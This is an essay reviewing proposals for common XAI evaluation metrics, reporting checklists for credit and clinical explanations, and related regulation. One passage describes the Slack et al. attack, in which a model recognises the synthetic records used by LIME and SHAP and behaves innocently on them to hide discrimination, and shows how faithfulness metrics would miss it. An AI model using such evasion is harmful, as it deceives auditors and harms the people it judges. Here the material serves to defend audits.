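In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue for common metrics in explainable AI (XAI). Researchers now use different metrics with different settings, which makes their results hard to compare and lets anyone choose the settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that such choices could change which method ranked first. Seth and Sankarapu also expect companies to struggle to show compliance with the EU's AI Act until there are agreed metrics.

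Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with metrics for the quality of explanations, but researchers have not agreed on which ones to use. The claim that any explanation is acceptable today because no such metrics exist is therefore an overstatement.

Seth and Sankarapu want metrics that hold up under hostile testing, adapt to different industries and need little enough computation to run on large models. They also want the metrics to be "tamper-proof", which they define as giving results that nobody can manipulate by choosing the settings. This is difficult for faithfulness metrics, because someone has to decide how to alter the input. In the debt example, the plain gradient scored better on an infidelity test that changed debt from 2 to 1.9, while the contribution relative to no debt scored better on one that changed it to 0. A standard could prescribe one of these changes so that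 nobody could adjust the setting to favour a method. But it would then treat all explanations as being about small changes, or all of them as being about a comparison with zero.

They propose core benchmarks for fidelity, robustness, clarity and comprehensibility, with further metrics for each industry. Healthcare metrics would emphasise detailed explanations with high confidence, and finance metrics would emphasise compliance, fairness and auditability. They give no formula, dataset or pass mark for either industry.

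A finance benchmark would need cases with a known correct answer. Researchers could build one from scorecards that only add up points, because anyone can calculate how far an applicant falls short on each factor. But in the earlier scorecard example, the main reason for refusal was payment history when the applicant was compared with people just above the pass mark, and credit use when compared with all applicants. The benchmark's designers would have to choose one comparison group, and a lender that lawfully used the other would score badly.

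Common scores also require agreed definitions. Seth and Sankarapu describe randomisation metrics as ensuring that an explanation stays stable under small changes. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, however, an explanation fails if it hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised. Velmurugan and colleagues found similar confusion over "completeness", which some researchers define by the number of cases an explanation covers and others by how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

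Seth and Sankarapu have a commercial interest in this subject. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025), a report they co-wrote on software for evaluating explanations, lists their affiliation as AryaXAI.com and Arya.ai in Mumbai. Gothi (2025) reports that Aurionpro has launched an AI platform for banks that combines Arya.ai's products with Lexsi Labs' research. According to CRN Asia's *Aurionpro unveils AurionAI*, Lexsi Labs has released a new version of DL Backtrace, an explanation method. Seth and Sankarapu helped develop the original version, which *Bridging the Gap in XAI* names as one of the few methods suited to models that combine text and images.

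A company in this business would probably gain if regulators required banks to score their explanations. This commercial interest does little to weaken the argument that metrics are easy to manipulate, because the evidence for it comes mainly from other researchers. But it is a good reason to have independent people choose the metrics.

### Objections to common scores

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the correct explanations for real models are unknown. A common score might therefore lead everyone to make the same mistake. One response is to test explanation methods on models for which the correct explanation is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which Bastings and colleagues plant words in the training texts that give away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an explanation method ranks them near the top. A method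 that passes can find a strong, simple clue, but it may do worse on a credit model that combines many weak clues.

More generally, a standard could require explanations to make specific claims that anyone who can run the model can check, such as "this model would have approved you if your credit history had been two years longer and nothing else had changed." Claims about the importance of an applicant's credit history are harder to check because there is no known true value to compare them with. However, confirming that a longer history would have changed the decision does not show how much each of several factors contributed to it.

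Another objection is that a score loses its value once people have a reason to optimise it. Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme case from Slack and colleagues, in which a model discriminates against real people while LIME and KernelSHAP produce explanations that make its decisions look innocent. Both methods run the model on artificial records, many of which do not resemble any real person's. A developer can train the model to recognise such records and apply a harmless rule to them.

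A faithfulness metric that also uses artificial records could miss the deception. Suppose the model rejects a low-income applicant because of race, but judges artificial records by income alone. The explanation attributes the rejection to income. When the metric raises the applicant's income, the altered record looks artificial, so the model considers only income and approves it. When the metric changes the applicant's race instead, the model again considers only income and rejects the record because the income is still low. These results suggest that the decision depended on income and that race had no effect.

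Seth and Sankarapu recommend adversarial testing and regular validation to prevent manipulation. Sarpong and Commey recommend using only realistic altered records, but this requires another model to identify them, and that model can be wrong too. Bordt and colleagues suggest comparing refusal rates among real applicants. An examiner could avoid the problem this way because the harmless rule would not apply to those applicants.

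Critics also doubt that one set of metrics could suit both medical imaging and financial auditing. In reply, Seth and Sankarapu propose a hybrid approach that adds industry-specific metrics and expert judgement to the core benchmarks. This approach works better for stability than for fidelity. SHAP users in any field need to know whether rerunning it with the same settings would change the top features, so one rule could require them all to report this. Fidelity has no such common test, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations of the same decision.

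After reviewing 65 studies of tabular data, Velmurugan and colleagues identified 20 criteria for evaluating explanations and wrote guidelines on when to use each, instead of recommending a single score. They give the example of an imaginary company that predicts problems in its business processes. The company wants to know whether the features in an explanation are enough to produce the prediction, which is a question of sufficiency, and whether the model would make the same prediction without a particular feature, which is a question of comprehensiveness. The company may therefore need both metrics for the same model.

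### A ten-item report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist lets researchers use any attribution method if they document its settings and the evidence for it. A sample entry could use the applicant that Shanklin and colleagues invented to test the Wells Fargo procedure. Delinquency adds 3 to this applicant's log-odds of default, and recent inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4, but neither adds anything alone.

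The entry below uses baseline Shapley values. The reference is a profile with none of these four problems, which we assume is just good enough for approval. The notice lists the top two factors, delinquency and inquiries.

| Item | Entry for this refusal |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | The lender's model, its version and training data; log-odds of default for this application |
| R2. Features | Four factors, each combining related columns; signed values, not rescaled |
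| R3. Reference | One profile just above the pass mark |
| R4. Value function | Unknown factors take the reference profile's values |
| R5. Sampling design | All 16 combinations of the four factors |
| R6. Mathematical guarantees | The values 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 add up to the full gap of 9.5 |
| R7. Approximation | Exact calculation, with no random sampling |
| R8. Sanity check | How far the values change after retraining on shuffled labels |
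| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness 5.5 and sufficiency 4 for the two named factors; no variation between reruns |
| R10. Known failure modes | Credit history and utilisation interact, so improving either lowers the log-odds by 4, twice its Shapley value |

The lender would have to retrain the model to complete R8, but the other numbers follow from the example. The two faithfulness scores in R9 conflict. Delinquency and inquiries have the best sufficiency score of any pair, but delinquency and utilisation have a better comprehensiveness score, at 7. A reader who saw only the sufficiency score would not know that utilisation mattered.

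The stability result in R9 is also misleading. Rerunning an exact calculation always gives the same answer, but the answer can change if the lender uses another reference. For example, a profile with high utilisation and a long credit history has the same score as the original reference, because high utilisation adds nothing by itself. Against this profile, the applicant's short credit history has a Shapley value of 4, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5 and utilisation 0. The total gap is still 9.5, but the notice would now name short credit history and delinquency. The checklist requires the lender to state the reference it used, but not to try another one.

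Sarpong and Commey provide a sample entry for TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model with 14 features. It gives an infidelity score but no stability score, although R9 calls for both. It also reports no sampling error, on the grounds that TreeSHAP is exact, but the reference consists of 1,000 sampled records. Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing a smaller set of such records could change the top features.

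The infidelity score of 0.012 in the sample entry is an average squared error, so the typical error is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points in the probability of default. Whether that is good depends on how much the test changed the predictions. An explanation that gave every feature a value of zero would have an infidelity equal to the average squared change in the prediction. Reporting that figure too would show how much better the actual explanation was than no explanation.

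The checklist lists disagreement between methods only as one of the known failure modes for R10, and a researcher can complete all ten items without running a second method. It also has no item for the explanation's purpose, even though Sarpong and Commey want the checklist to help readers decide whether an attribution suits the user's question. They offer it as a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it.

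### Checklists for clinical explanations

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), presents a 14-item checklist for AI tools that support clinical decisions. The checklist starts with purpose and is based on a qualitative study and earlier research. Its contents differ considerably from Sarpong and Commey's.

| Subject | Sarpong and Commey | CLIX-M |
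|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the explanation | No separate item | State it |
| Reference and value function | State both | No separate item |
| Correctness | Report a faithfulness metric | Compare with ground truth where available |
| Uncertainty | Report sampling error and stability | Resample the data or retrain the model |
| Disagreement between methods | Mention it as a possible failure mode | Measure shared features and matching signs |
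| Users' opinions | No item | Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability |

To measure disagreement, CLIX-M recommends feature agreement across a group of patients and sign agreement for each patient. Sign agreement could detect a conflict like the one over the bankruptcy. Group-level feature agreement can miss conflicts over individual patients. It can also be high by chance, but CLIX-M lists two alternatives that correct for chance, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

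Brankovic and colleagues point out that different features can reflect the same medical problem. One method might emphasise a patient's respiratory rate and another the flow of oxygen, although both indicate trouble with breathing. The feature agreement metric would count this as a disagreement. Grouping related features before comparing the lists would prevent that. Lenders group features this way when they combine several measures of past borrowing into one factor.

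Clinicians using CLIX-M rate each explanation on four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues set no pass marks, leaving the acceptable level to depend on the use. They advise against combining the ratings into a single score, because an explanation can be highly relevant without suggesting any action. The coherence rating measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

They recommend showing clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others as optional context at most. This could make explanations less faithful. For example, they consider a long hospital stay less useful to show because nobody can undo it, even though it signals a higher risk of deterioration. If it were the main reason for a prediction, a clinician might see only the minor reasons. A US lender, by contrast, must disclose every principal reason for a refusal, including those the applicant cannot change.

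Some researchers already treat CLIX-M as a set of requirements to meet. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* (2026) describes explanations of blood-sugar predictions for people with diabetes. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers consulted the medical literature. The researchers concluded that the patterns reflected real clinical mechanisms and met the CLIX-M requirement for plausibility. Agreement with protocols and literature is good evidence of plausibility, but according to CLIX-M, popular explanation methods do not establish causes.

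*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026) notes that no validated instrument yet measures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance. Brankovic and colleagues describe CLIX-M as provisional and plan to revise it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they approach agreement.

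*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a 27-item checklist, developed from 65 possible items, for reporting studies of clinical prediction models built with either traditional statistics or machine learning. Its definition of model evaluation includes how well a model separates patients with and without a condition, whether its probabilities match actual outcomes, and whether it is clinically useful, but none of these measures the accuracy of an explanation.

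Brankovic and colleagues designed CLIX-M partly because they thought TRIPOD+AI did not fully address how to evaluate explanations and use them in practice. TRIPOD+AI emphasizes the model's performance, which is consistent with the views of three people who helped write it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend validating models over relying on explanations. A hospital could use both checklists, since good results on one would not make up for poor results on the other.

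### What official rules require

Regulators have so far focused on the process of justifying an AI system. None of the official texts discussed here sets a metric or pass mark for explanations, or specifically requires an organisation to disclose when two explanation methods disagree.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A provider could meet this accuracy requirement even if no one had tested the explanations of its credit model's decisions.

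The EU has postponed Article 13. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for some other high-risk systems will not apply until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

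Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not itself postponed, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are postponed. The right's usefulness before December 2027 is therefore uncertain. Article 86 also does not define what counts as a main element, so a lender would face the same choice between references as under US law.

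The EU's data protection law already gives people a related right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of the company's automated assessment. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

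The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling people to what extent a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP values are a poor substitute for this test. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to test specific changes, although it doesn't prescribe any method.

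The court also ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This could allow someone other than the company to examine the model, which Bordt and colleagues consider essential when the parties have opposing interests.

Other official texts are voluntary, including *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2021. Under its four principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The institute distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision,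 so a system that gives a correct diagnosis with a false explanation would still violate the third principle. The publication does not set a required level of accuracy for either.

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, gives guidance on choosing explanation methods to suit the objectives of different groups, such as developers, policymakers and users. This fits the evidence that different purposes need different explanations. But organisations that follow it still have to decide how to show that a chosen method works.

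Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom issued joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, its performance and limitations, and the logic behind its output when that is available. A black-box device can therefore follow the principles without a post-hoc explanation. This avoids forcing manufacturers to add unreliable explanations to their products, a danger that *Beware explanations from AI in health care* identified.

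*Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, notes that current methods for explaining AI models can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that bank supervisors could accept less explainable models when they perform better, provided that banks manage the risks through safeguards such as monitoring and human oversight. A bank would then have to justify the model and its safeguards together, with the explanation as only one part of the evidence.

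Canada's guideline on model risk, E-23, follows the same general approach. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Banks and insurers must match their controls to the risk of each model and consider explainability, among other matters. One bank's reviewer could insist on recalculating the reasons for a loan refusal with a second reference, while another's could approve the same explanation without that check.
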